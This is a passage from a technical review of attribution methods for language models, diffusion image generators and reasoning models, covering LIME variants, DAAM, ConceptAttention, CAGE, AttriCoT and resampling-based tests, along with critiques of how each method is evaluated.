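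| Altered prompts | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 128 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 256 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

They conclude that alignment between the surrogate and the model peaks early as the number of altered prompts grows, and they recommend an intermediate number. A simpler explanation for the early peak is that the regression partly fits noise when it has only 32 observations. With 256, it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained for all three models, even though the prompt has just six words. They chose the Wasserstein distance based on a similar comparison, with only 30 altered prompts.

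The evidence for faithfulness is weaker still. Dehghani and colleagues marked the important words in ten prompts by hand and measured how well gSMILE's scores picked them out for each model. Then they compared the results with the models' published accuracy on other benchmarks:

| Model | Published accuracy | Agreement with marked words (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.69 | 0.84 |
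| Claude 2.1 | 0.79 | 0.88 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.994, and the paper presents this as evidence that the attributions are faithful. But two of the three models have the same agreement score, so the correlation shows little more than that Claude scored higher in both columns. With three data points, even a correlation this high has a p-value of about 0.07. Two other measures of agreement gave correlations of about 0.80, with p-values around 0.4.

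Testing many more models would not have fixed the argument, because agreement with the words people consider important measures how plausible an explanation is, not how faithful it is to the model. Comparing gSMILE's scores with random scores in a deletion test would have been more informative.

Dehghani and colleagues report other limits. Deleting a word can change the answer a lot even when it barely changes the prompt's meaning, and broken prompts can cause hallucinations, which add noise to the regression. The explanations are also sensitive to irrelevant changes. When the researchers added a single token to the end of each prompt, the overlap between the sets of important words before and after was 0.62 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.45 for the other two models, where 1 means identical sets.

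### Energy-based surrogates

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* trains one small network in advance instead of fitting a separate regression for each prompt. The training data come from 20,000 prompts and answers collected from the language model being explained. The network learns to assign a low number, called energy, to prompts and answers that belong together and a high number to mismatched ones. Many of the training pairs have sentences missing, so the network also learns which parts of an answer go with which parts of a prompt.

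A second network, the interpreter, learns to select the prompt sentences behind a chosen part of the answer. Its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = E(x_{\text{selected}},\, y_T) - E(x_{\text{rest}},\, y_T) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

where $E$ is the energy, $y_T$ is the chosen part of the answer, and $m$ holds the selection scores for the sentences. The selected sentences should match that part of the answer well and the remaining ones badly, and the last term keeps the selection small. Once trained, the interpreter explains an answer without calling the language model at all.

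The study compares the log-probability version of LIME with a text-only version. The text-only version generates a new answer for each damaged prompt and uses BERTScore to measure how similar that answer is to the target sentence. BERTScore matches words by their meaning in context, so it tolerates paraphrases.

The main test used short biographies. The prompt lists facts about a person, one per sentence, and tells the model to use nothing else. The researchers kept only the sentences that a method had selected, generated a new biography, and estimated how strongly it implied the original target sentence. Then they removed the selected sentences and repeated the test. A good selection has a high score when kept and a low score when removed. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with a second measure in the last column:

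| Method | Selection kept | Selection removed | Gap | Gap by log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.408 | 0.652 | −0.244 | −0.180 |
| Matching words and names | 0.602 | 0.542 | 0.060 | 0.725 |
| Energy-based surrogate | 0.620 | 0.512 | 0.108 | 0.124 |
| LIME, text only | 0.659 | 0.529 | 0.131 | 0.421 |

The energy-based surrogate clearly beat random selection, but LIME beat the surrogate on both measures. The same was true on Google's Gemma 2 9B, where the gaps in the main test were 0.228 and 0.250. By log-likelihood, simply matching words and names beat both methods. The study discounts this measure because it rewards exact wording, but when a biography restates a list of facts, shared names and numbers are fairly good evidence of where a sentence came from.

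Removing the selected sentences had a limited effect for every method. With LIME's selection removed, the new biography still scored 0.529 for implying the original sentence. The study attributes this to models' ability to write plausible text from memory. This seems likely, since the models didn't stick to the facts they were given. In one sample, the prompt said that the baseball player Craig Paquette had hit 99 home runs and played his last game in 2003, but Llama wrote 379 and 2006.

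However, part of the limit probably comes from the scoring, which has only two possible outcomes: the new text implies the sentence or contradicts it. A biography that leaves out the birth date does neither, yet it can score around 0.5. The log-likelihood results also suggest that the scoring is partly responsible. Removing the sentences found by word matching eliminated about 80% of the likelihood that the prompt had added to the target sentence, so removal had a large effect when measured by exact wording.

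The surrogate's main advantage is that it needs fewer model calls when there are many answers to explain. It takes as many calls up front as text-only LIME uses on 20 prompts, and its explanations then require no further calls. ContextCite uses 32 calls per answer, so it reaches the same total after 625 answers, though it only works where token probabilities are available. However, the surrogate never checks an individual answer against the model that generated it. It selects sentences that usually go with such an answer, so if the model did something unusual with this particular prompt, the explanation may miss it.

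## Attention maps in image generators

LIME and leave-one-out are hard to apply to image generators, because even a small change to the prompt can produce a completely different picture. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem with Stable Diffusion, an open text-to-image model, in *What the DAAM*. Gradients were impractical too, since they would have needed a backward pass for every pixel through every step of generation. Tang and colleagues instead made heat maps from attention weights. These maps show fairly well where an object is, but they don't explain why the picture came out as it did.

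### From noise to a picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. Its developers trained it by adding random noise to captioned pictures and having a network predict that noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is a compressed version of the picture, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $x_t$ is the mixture the network receives. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ sets the proportions, from almost pure picture to almost pure noise. Generation runs in the opposite direction:

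1. A text encoder turns each token of the prompt into a vector.
2. The software fills a small grid with random numbers.
3. The network predicts the noise in the grid, using the text vectors, and the software removes part of it.
4. Step 3 repeats, often 30 to 50 times.
5. A decoder turns the finished grid into pixels.

In step 3, the network usually makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt. The software then multiplies the difference between them, often by 7.5, which pulls the picture towards the prompt.

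The prompt enters the network through cross-attention. This uses the same formula as attention in a language model, but the queries come from image patches, while the keys and values come from the text tokens. Each patch has a weight for each word, and arranging all the patches' weights for one word in a grid produces a heat map for that word.

These weights affect the picture. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) edited pictures by changing the prompt and preserved the layout by controlling the attention maps.

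### DAAM

A single picture produces a separate map for every head, layer and denoising step. Tang and colleagues' method, DAAM, enlarges them all to the size of the picture and adds them up:

$$D_k[x,y] = \sum_{t}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \tilde A^{(t,\ell,h)}_k[x,y]$$

where $\tilde A^{(t,\ell,h)}_k[x,y]$ is the enlarged weight that position $(x,y)$ gives to word $k$ at step $t$, in layer $\ell$ and head $h$. To get an outline, DAAM keeps every position that reaches a certain fraction of the map's maximum, with 0.4 working best.

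Tang and colleagues generated 100 pictures from ordinary captions and 100 from captions with shuffled nouns, and outlined the objects by hand. The score is the area where the two outlines overlap, divided by the area they cover together. These are the average percentages for 80 common types of object:

| Method | Ordinary captions | Shuffled nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Marking the whole picture | 20.4 | 19.5 |
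| STEGO, trained without outlines | 35.8 | 42.9 |
| DAAM | 64.8 | 60.8 |
| Mask2Former, trained on outlines | 84.0 | 80.0 |

DAAM outlined objects well for a method not trained to do so, although it had the prompt to work from, an advantage over STEGO. Human raters judged its maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives to be roughly "good". Tang and colleagues accurately describe these ratings as evidence of plausibility.

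They then used the maps to study two kinds of failure. The first involves related objects. Given "a giraffe and a zebra", Stable Diffusion often drew only one of the animals. Across 1,000 prompts, both objects appeared in 52% of pictures when they were related and 61% when they were not. The maps of related words overlapped by 46.7% on average, against 22.9% for unrelated ones. Pictures with little overlap were correct 72–78% of the time, and those with a lot of overlap 10–36% of the time.

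Overlap between attention maps is therefore a useful warning sign, but it may be a result of the failure rather than its cause. If the picture contains only one animal, the maps for "giraffe" and "zebra" are both likely to highlight it, whatever caused the other animal to be left out.

The second failure involves adjectives: on average, 38% of an adjective's map lay outside the map of its noun. In the prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", the map for "rusty" also covered much of the shed. When Tang and colleagues held the attention maps constant to preserve the layout and replaced "rusty" with "wooden", the shed turned wooden as well. This is better evidence than the map alone, because they changed the word and observed the effect.

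### Information that bypasses the word

A heat map for "giraffe" covers only the information that image patches draw from that token's vector, but the prompt can also affect the picture through other tokens. CLIP, the text encoder in Stable Diffusion, processes text from left to right, so each token's vector can include information from earlier words. The vector for the token that marks the end of the prompt can include information from the whole prompt.

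In *Padding Tone*, Toker, Galil and colleagues (2025) measured how much these other tokens contain. They replaced selected text vectors with vectors from an empty prompt and generated the picture again. When they kept only the end token's vector from the original prompt, Stable Diffusion 2 produced pictures that matched the prompt almost as well as with the full text. The CLIP score, an automatic measure of this match, was 0.31 instead of 0.33. Tang and colleagues studied the same generation of the model, so DAAM's word maps leave out a token that can convey nearly the whole prompt by itself.

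Yi, Li and colleagues (*Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, 2024) swapped the end tokens of 3,000 pairs of prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.5. The pictures usually matched the prompt that supplied the end tokens. When the words "a brown chair" came with the end tokens of "a blue bird", the model drew a bird but kept some of the brown. The token at the start of the prompt received more than 90% of the attention, although it contains no information about the prompt. This resembles the attention sinks in language models.

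Image generators pad short prompts to a fixed length with meaningless tokens. Toker and colleagues found that these tokens can also affect the image, depending on the model. Stable Diffusion 2 and its larger successor SDXL do not use them. In two models whose text encoders had been adapted to image generation, the padding picked up some of the prompt's meaning during encoding. In FLUX, a newer model, the padding carried no prompt information after encoding but picked some up during denoising, because text and image tokens update each other at that stage. Images generated from FLUX's padding alone had a CLIP score of 0.22, about halfway between the scores for an empty prompt (0.10) and the full prompt (0.33).

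However, a word's vector doesn't always carry information from the rest of the prompt. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) generated pictures in FLUX from the vectors of single words or phrases and checked whether other parts of the prompt appeared in them. In 89% of nearly 16,000 pairs, they did not. For example, the picture generated from the vector for "dog" in "a green dog" contained no green. One exception was "a pool by a table", where the vector for "pool" produced a pool table.

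Another prompt asked for a standing zebra beside a bus station, and the model drew a zebra crossing instead of the animal. A heat map for "zebra" would probably highlight the crossing, which is the correct location, but it wouldn't show that "bus station" had changed the meaning of the word. Kaplan and colleagues found this by encoding "standing zebra" separately and inserting the new vectors into the original prompt, after which the model drew the animal. On 110 prompts chosen for such errors, this reduced the error rate of one FLUX model from 94% to 14%.

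### Steps that no longer need the text

DAAM adds up the maps from all steps as if they were equally important. Yi and colleagues tested when the text matters by switching to the empty prompt partway through a 50-step run. They measured how similar the result was to the normal picture, with 1 for identical pictures:

| Steps without the prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | PixArt-Alpha |
|---|---|---|
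| Last 20 | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| Last 30 | 0.971 | 0.744 |
| Last 40 | 0.838 | 0.643 |

In Stable Diffusion, the first 20 steps or so settle the overall shapes, and the model then adds detail mostly from the picture itself. *Faster Diffusion via Temporal Attention Decomposition* (2024) similarly found that the later version 2.1 hardly needs cross-attention after 10 steps. PixArt-Alpha depends on the text for longer.

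Tang and colleagues nevertheless found that including every step improved DAAM's outlines. This makes sense, because an object is easier to locate once it is nearly finished. But a step can therefore make the map more accurate even when the word has almost no effect on the picture at that step.

### Two objects with swapped colours

Suppose the prompt is "a red cube and a blue ball", and the model draws a blue cube and a red ball. The maps for "cube" and "ball" will probably outline the right objects, but the maps for "red" and "blue" are harder to interpret.

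The table shows two ways one patch of the ball could turn red. Each cell gives the patch's attention weight on a token multiplied by a made-up value, which is positive if the token's content pushes the patch towards red and negative if it pushes the patch towards blue. The other words have zero weight.

| Token | Attention to the wrong word | Colour from the end token |
|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.90 × 0 = 0 | 0.90 × 0 = 0 |
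| red | 0.04 × 1 = 0.04 | 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 |
| blue | 0.01 × (−1) = −0.01 | 0.04 × (−1) = −0.04 |
| ball | 0.03 × 0 = 0 | 0.03 × 0 = 0 |
| End token | 0.02 × 0 = 0 | 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 |
| Total | 0.03 | 0.03 |

In the first case, the map for "red" covers the ball, so a user can see that the colour went to the wrong object. In the second case, the map for "blue" correctly covers the ball, and a user cannot tell from any word's map why the ball is red.

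Even the first map doesn't establish what made the ball red. The ball may have turned reddish early on because of the random starting noise, and its patches may then have matched the word "red" in later steps. A map summed over all steps can't distinguish this from the word making the ball red. Viewing the maps step by step, as the tool in *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) allows, would at least show whether the color or the match came first.

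The map also doesn't show why the mismatch occurred. With a left-to-right encoder, the vector for "ball" may contain "red", which comes earlier in the prompt, but the vector for "cube" can't contain "blue". The cube's colour must therefore have come from another token or the noise.

A better test is to keep the same starting noise, replace the vector for "red" or the end token with an empty one, and check whether the ball is still red. Changing the prompt partway through generation, as *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions* (2025) does, could show when the colour was determined. One could also correct the attention, as Rassin, Hirsch and colleagues (2023) do in *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models* by aligning attention maps so that attributes match their objects. If this corrects the colours, attention is a practical place to intervene, though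 the error may have started elsewhere.

Attention maps are more dependable as an early warning that an object will be missing. According to *Diffusion Probe* (2026), the attention for a word quickly settles on a compact region when the model will draw the object properly, but tends to spread over irrelevant regions or keep shifting when generation is going wrong.

### Sharper maps

One response to DAAM's weaknesses is to extract a better signal from the model. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) uses only the attention heads most relevant to a concept instead of averaging all of them. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) goes further and replaces the attention weights.

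Their method runs on FLUX. The user picks some concepts, such as "dragon" and "sky", and the software passes them through the network alongside the prompt. Concept tokens take in information from the picture and from each other, but the picture and the prompt ignore them. In each layer, the method compares the output vector of a patch, $o_x$, with the output vector of each concept, $o_c$:

$$\phi = \mathrm{softmax}(o_x o_c^{\top})$$

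It then averages the results over the last ten of FLUX's 18 layers of this type. Unlike attention weights, output vectors reflect the content that attention passes on.

Helbling and colleagues tested the maps on photographs with the same overlap measure that Tang and colleagues used:

| Method | ImageNet, one main object | Pascal VOC, one class | Pascal VOC, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptAttention (FLUX) | 71.04 | 76.45 | 51.39 |
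| Raw attention (FLUX) | 59.90 | 54.77 | 27.04 |
| DAAM (SDXL) | 64.56 | 55.95 | 10.97 |
| DINO attention | 69.44 | 64.33 | not tested |

ConceptAttention is clearly better at locating things, especially when a picture contains several kinds of object. But this isn't evidence that its maps faithfully explain how a prompt produced a picture. For the test, the researchers added noise to real photographs and passed them through FLUX, so no prompt had produced the pictures. The concepts also don't have to appear in the prompt, and by design they can't affect the picture. A map for "sky" shows where FLUX represents sky, even if the prompt doesn't mention it.

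DINO, a vision model that doesn't generate pictures, came within two points of ConceptAttention on ImageNet. Mask2Former, which has no access to Stable Diffusion's computations, located objects in Stable Diffusion's pictures far better than DAAM did. A high score shows that a method can recognise what is in the finished picture.

Helbling and colleagues mostly make the narrower claim that their maps show how a diffusion model "sees" an image, and the results support it. To show that the maps explain generation, they would have to change the vectors that produce a map and check whether the corresponding part of the picture changes.

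### Changing the computation

Several studies from 2026 intervene on the model in this way, though they test attention weights rather than ConceptAttention. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) blocked the tokens that received the most attention in Stable Diffusion 3. Almost all of these were text tokens. On 553 prompts, blocking the top token for each head in one middle layer had no measurable effect on how well the pictures matched the prompt.

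The pictures did change. In a stricter test on 64 prompts, Wu and Summa blocked the same token in all heads of the layer. The visible difference from the original picture was 0.347 on a scale where 0 means identical, compared with 0.053 for blocking a random token. High attention was therefore a reasonable guide to which tokens affected the details of a picture, but a poor guide to which ones kept it on topic. The automatic scores used to measure topic could miss subtle errors such as swapped colours. Wu and Summa checked colours, positions and counts separately and found no damage, but on only 24 prompts.

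Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, measured attention in Alibaba's Qwen-Image. This model's text encoder is a chat model, so the software wraps each prompt in the standard markers of a conversation. On short prompts, 76% of the attention from picture to text went to the five markers after the prompt. On long prompts the share was 29%, but each marker still received about seven times as much attention as a word.

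To find out which heads determine the object, Li and colleagues generated images from the prompts "An apple" and "A banana", copying the internal vectors of more and more heads from the banana run into the apple run. The apple run produced a banana after they had copied about 18% of the 1,440 heads, starting with those that paid least attention to the prompt. It did not produce one when they started with the heads that paid most attention to the prompt. This result doesn't prove that the markers store the object's identity, because copying a head's vectors may also copy parts of the banana picture.

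In a second, more direct experiment, Li and colleagues found that the apple remained when they stopped the markers from attending to the prompt, but disappeared within the first two layers when they stopped the markers from attending to the picture. They interpret this to mean that the prompt enters the picture in the first layer, the markers collect the object's identity from the picture in the second, and later layers take it from the markers. If this is right, a map of attention to the word "apple" misses most of the steps by which the word affects the picture. These experiments used a single denoising step and a simple prompt, so longer runs may work differently.

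Li and colleagues also removed heads during the last 80% of a normal run. Removing the 288 heads that attended most to the prompt lowered accuracy on a test of object correctness only from 76.1% to 75.5%, while removing 288 random heads lowered it to 51.3%. So for most of the run, the heads that look most informative on a word map were among the least necessary for drawing the right objects, although removing them lowered visual quality.

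Attention can also shift without harming the results. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) added extra tokens to several image generators. In some set-ups these tokens changed where the attention went, but prompt-matching scores stayed the same or improved slightly. The study also found that disturbing the heads with the strongest attention sinks changed the output more than disturbing random heads, so a head whose map looks uninformative may still have an important effect on the output.

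## Attributing the answer of a model that reasons in steps

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before it answers. This working can run to thousands of tokens. Because it becomes part of the model's input, a word in the prompt can affect the answer either directly or by shaping a reasoning step that then shapes the answer. The indirect effect is called mediated influence. An attribution of the answer alone credits this influence to the reasoning step rather than to the prompt word.

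### Direct and total influence

Suppose a model reads a prompt, writes one reasoning step and then answers. If 0.9 of the answer is attributed to the step and 0.1 to the prompt, and the step is attributed entirely to the prompt, then the prompt's direct share is 0.1 but its total share is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.0. Both numbers are correct, because the direct share measures the prompt's role once the step is written, while the total share also counts its role in producing the step.

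When the prompt has several sentences, the difference can change how they rank. Suppose someone asks how much change Ana gets when she buys cinema tickets. The model writes "Three tickets cost €36" and then answers €14.

| Sentence in the prompt | Direct weight on the answer | Weight on the step | Total weight on the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets cost €12 each. | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.35 |
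| Ana buys three. | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.35 |
| She pays with a €50 note. | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |

The remaining 0.6 of the answer's direct weight is on the step. The banknote has six times the direct weight of the ticket price, but all three sentences have about the same total weight, as someone checking the sum would expect.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, measured the effect on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had to find several facts scattered through a long text. They attributed its correct answers with AttnLRP, the propagation method that did well on Tan and colleagues' single-token errors. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of the attribution rose from about 80% to over 90%. Leaving the model's own words out of the heatmap doesn't solve the problem. When they ranked the input tokens alone, the share of relevant tokens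 that placed in the top tenth fell from 26% to below 10% as the reasoning grew.

Influence can also be spread over many weak routes. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model reasons about a picture of an officer, and the evidence that people judged decisive is the officer's cap. Direct attribution ranked the cap 164th of 176 image patches. Following only the strongest route through the reasoning moved it to 51st, and adding up all routes moved it to 2nd. This is one chosen example, but it illustrates why following only the strongest route can fail.

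### CAGE

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) proposed CAGE, a general way to add up the routes. CAGE takes any attribution method that works for a single prediction and applies it to every sentence the model wrote, scoring all earlier sentences in both the prompt and the answer. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that each generated sentence's incoming weights add up to 1.

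The result is a graph in which links run only from earlier sentences to later ones. If row $i$ of the matrix $A$ holds the weights of sentence $i$ on all earlier sentences, the total influence is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The entries of $A$ are the direct links, those of $A^2$ are the routes through one intermediate sentence, and so on. The series ends because no sentence can draw on a later one. For the cinema tickets, the formula gives the totals in the table.

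The direct method, which Walker and Ewetz call row attribution, uses the same base scores but discards the links between generated sentences. They compared the two with five base methods, including Integrated Gradients and sentence deletion, on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They used three datasets:

- Facts contains lists of nine claims from Wikipedia. The model has to repeat three of them, and the attribution explains two of the three.
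- Math contains arithmetic problems with "Unrelated sentence." inserted among the real ones. The attribution explains the final sentence.
- MorehopQA contains questions that require combining facts, such as counting letters in the first name of a film's director.

The faithfulness tests measure how the probability of the original output falls as sentences are deleted from the prompt. RISE is the area under that probability curve, and MAS also accounts for the size of the attribution scores. Lower is better for both.

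| Test | CAGE better than the direct method | Average gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness on MorehopQA and Facts, 8B models | 40 of 40 | 11% | 30% |
| Faithfulness on MorehopQA and Facts, smaller models | 40 of 40 | 11% | 28% |
| Faithfulness on Math, all four models | 40 of 40 | 16% | 37% |
| Coverage of the relevant sentences on Math | 17 of 20 | 40% | 134% |

The consistency is impressive, but the 40 tests in each row are not independent, because they reuse the same prompts with two related measures. The size of the gain depends heavily on the base method. On Facts with the 8-billion Qwen model, one deletion-based method improved from 0.305 to 0.215 on MAS, while another barely changed on RISE, from 0.185 to 0.184. Walker and Ewetz left out surrogate methods such as ContextCite, so the results only support adding the links to a method that lacks them.

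The 40% gain in coverage is weaker evidence than it looks. Coverage counts a relevant sentence as found if its share of the attribution is between half and one and a half times an equal split among the relevant sentences. If a problem has three relevant sentences and two unrelated ones, an attribution that scores all five equally gives each 0.2. The accepted range is 0.17 to 0.5, so this uninformative attribution gets perfect coverage. CAGE tends to spread credit more evenly than the direct method, which raises its coverage whether or not the credit goes to the right sentences.

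CAGE's scaling also hides how much the prompt mattered. Each generated sentence's weights add up to 1, so the prompt always receives all the credit. If a model recalls a fact from its training and deleting prompt sentences lowers the fact's log-probability by only 0.02 and 0.01, CAGE turns these effects into weights of 0.67 and 0.33. Setting negative scores to zero also hides any sentence that made the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz tried relaxing both rules and mostly got worse results, because the values grew out of control or cancelled each other along the routes.

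Multiplying weights also assumes that credit passes evenly through a sentence. Suppose the step had been "Three tickets cost €36, and Ben has an aisle seat." The answer uses only the first half, but CAGE would pass some of the credit back to the prompt sentence about Ben's seat. Attention rollout has the same weakness when it multiplies weights through the layers. Walker and Ewetz describe CAGE as an abstraction for tracing influence through text and say that it doesn't directly interpret the model's internal computation.

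### Faster tracing, and a broader target

Working out every link is slow for long reasoning. Pan and colleagues' own method, FlashTrace, treats the answer as one block and scores everything before it in a single pass. It then treats the reasoning as a second block, weights each reasoning token by the score it has just received, and traces that block back to the input. The final scores are

$$w_{\text{final}} = w_{\text{input}}^{(0)} + \rho_0\, w_{\text{input}}^{(1)}$$

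where $w_{\text{input}}^{(0)}$ holds the input's scores from the first pass, $\rho_0$ is the share that went to the reasoning, and $w_{\text{input}}^{(1)}$ holds the input's scores from the second pass. One extra pass is enough for the cinema tickets, since the answer depends on a single step. In a longer chain, some credit remains stuck in the middle.

FlashTrace took under 20 seconds for 5,000 generated tokens, while the fastest alternative took more than 38 minutes. On MorehopQA, tracing each token separately was somewhat more faithful, with a RISE score of 0.116 against FlashTrace's 0.128 (lower is better), but took 15 times as long. In one task that required following a chain of variable assignments, FlashTrace found 66% of the relevant tokens and the next-best method found 20%. FlashTrace found only 7.5% when the model had to look up eight keys in a long text.

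Pan and colleagues' faithfulness test measures the probability of the reasoning and the answer together. If it scored only "€14" and left "Three tickets cost €36" in place, blanking out the ticket price would have little effect on the score, and direct attribution might look adequate.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the whole stored response as the target of the attribution. The method calculates the response's log-probability with the original prompt and again with the chosen prompt tokens masked, then divides the difference among those tokens. It works backwards through the network like a gradient method, but uses the slope between the two runs instead of the slope at the input. In the earlier example of the saturated word "superb", this slope gives the correct effect of 3.0, whereas the gradient gives 0.016. The scores can be negative, and they add up to the measured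 difference.

On the same Qwen3 model, DeltaTrace had a better RISE score (lower is better) than FlashTrace on 10 of 13 tasks, with the largest improvement on competition mathematics, from 0.349 to 0.232. It did worse on the three tasks that required looking up several keys. But DeltaTrace explains the whole response, and most users have a narrower question in mind. If the response contains 4,000 tokens of reasoning and a ten-token answer, the scores mostly explain why the model worded its reasoning as it did.

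### AttriCoT

A person checking a trace may want to know where a particular step came from. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, estimate the effect of every part of a given trace on every later part. Their method, AttriCoT, uses a structural causal model, a set of equations that state how each variable depends on its causes. The variables are units of text, such as sentences, and the equation for output unit $t$ is

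$$\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \alpha_{s,t}\, z_s + \sum_{\tau=1}^{t-1} \beta_{\tau,t}\, z_\tau + \gamma_t + u_t$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, with $S$ units, and $y_{<t}$ is the output before unit $t$. Each $z$ is 1 if its unit is present and 0 if it has been removed. The coefficient $\alpha_{s,t}$ is the score of prompt unit $s$, $\beta_{\tau,t}$ is the score of earlier output unit $\tau$, $\gamma_t$ is a constant, and $u_t$ covers everything else. In practice, Wei and colleagues average the log-probability over the tokens of a unit so that long units don't dominate.

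The basic version removes one unit at a time, so a prompt with $S$ units and an output with $T$ units need $S + T$ forward passes. For a four-sentence question and a 60-sentence response, that is 64 passes. Each pass gives the likelihood of every later unit, so the number of passes grows linearly with the length of the text rather than quadratically.

Although it uses a causal model, this version amounts to leave-one-out, because it makes one removal for each unknown coefficient and the regression fits perfectly without the optional penalty. It can therefore miss an intermediate result that appears twice in the trace, just as leave-one-out misses a fact that appears twice in a document. A version that takes more compute also removes randomly chosen pairs, as many as there are single removals. With 64 units there are 2,016 possible pairs, so 64 random ones will usually not include the pair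 that matters.

Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models and five datasets of mathematics, science, general knowledge and logic puzzles. They removed the highest-ranked units and measured how much less likely the later unit became. In 19 of 20 comparisons, AttriCoT beat the closest alternative, which hides one sentence at a time and measures the change in the model's predictions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it beat the better version of that method by between 3% and 19%. Like the tests of ContextCite, this test favours the method it evaluates, because AttriCoT was built around the same measure. An experimental version that removed attention weights instead of text scored at most about half as high as AttriCoT.

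The scores also show that the question's direct influence was high at the start of the trace, fell, and rose again somewhere between the middle and the last fifth. Wei and colleagues interpret this rise as the model checking a result against the question, but they have not yet confirmed this.

AttriCoT measures only direct effects. When it removes the ticket price, the step "Three tickets cost €36" stays in the trace, so the price will score high for that step and low for the answer. Multiplying the scores along a route, as CAGE does, would not give a total effect here, because the first equation predicts how likely the step is, while the second depends on whether the step is present.

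### When the model writes the sentence again

Methods that remove a sentence from a reasoning trace and hold the rest fixed don't let the model respond to the removal. If it could respond, it might reason differently or write the sentence again. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that a single trace is not enough to establish what a sentence did. A model defines a distribution over many possible traces, and researchers have to sample from it.

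The basic procedure comes from Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*. To measure the importance of one sentence:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and record the final answers.
2. Discard the continuations that begin with a sentence of similar meaning.
3. Let the model continue 100 times with the original sentence in place.
4. Measure the difference between the two distributions of answers with the KL divergence.

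Bogdan and colleagues applied this to 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on difficult mathematics problems. They also tried a test that needs less computation, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer. Calculations changed the forced answers most, while plans and second thoughts had the largest effect when the model could continue freely.

For example, a model had to count the binary digits of the hexadecimal number 66666, and began by reasoning that five digits with four bits each make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 starts with a zero in binary. Once the model has decided to multiply five by four, it will write "20" in almost every continuation. Forcing an answer therefore attributes the answer to the sentence containing the multiplication, whereas resampling attributes it to the earlier decision to multiply.

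Attention was a poor substitute for resampling. Bogdan and colleagues found attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences, but the attention a sentence received from these heads had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with its effect on later sentences. Blocking all attention to a sentence gave a correlation of 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider these correlations substantial because blocking attention measures direct effects, while resampling measures total effects. A user who relied on attention to find the important steps would still often choose the wrong ones.

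Discarding continuations that repeat the sentence immediately does not help if the model repeats it later. Macar and colleagues therefore measure a sentence's resilience. They resample from the sentence's position and look for the closest match in the new text. If the match is close enough, they resample again from that match. The resilience score is the number of rounds until the idea no longer reappears. They then recalculate the sentence's importance using only traces in which the idea never reappears.

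Suppose a model answers "yes" in 90% of continuations that contain a certain plan. If the plan is removed and the model generates 100 new continuations from that point, 60 begin by restating the plan, 30 return to it later, and 10 never mention it. The model also answers "yes" in 90% of those 30, but in only 20% of the last 10.

| Comparison with the 90% | Continuations used | Share of "yes" | KL divergence |
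|---|---|---|---|
| Plan not restated immediately | 40 | 72.5% | 0.12 |
| Plan never mentioned | 10 | 20% | 1.36 |

The plan looks about eleven times as important under the stricter comparison, but that comparison has only ten continuations, so the estimate is noisy. The ten may also be unusual in other ways. For example, an obstacle that came up in the reasoning could have both kept the model from returning to the plan and led it to answer "no".

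### The sentence with a 99% "no" rate

Macar and colleagues also used resampling to study how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a job applicant. They generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, continued each trace once from every sentence, and grouped sentences with similar meanings. They measured each group's effect as the average change in the rate of "yes" decisions after the model wrote a sentence from that group.

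When the model wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it decided against the applicant 99% of the time. But the sentence itself had almost no causal effect. The earlier reasoning had already settled the decision, so the chance of "no" was about the same just before the sentence as just after it. An attribution of the final word "No" would probably rank this sentence first. That ranking would correctly describe the direct influence on the word, but it wouldn't help someone who wants to know why the model turned the applicant down.

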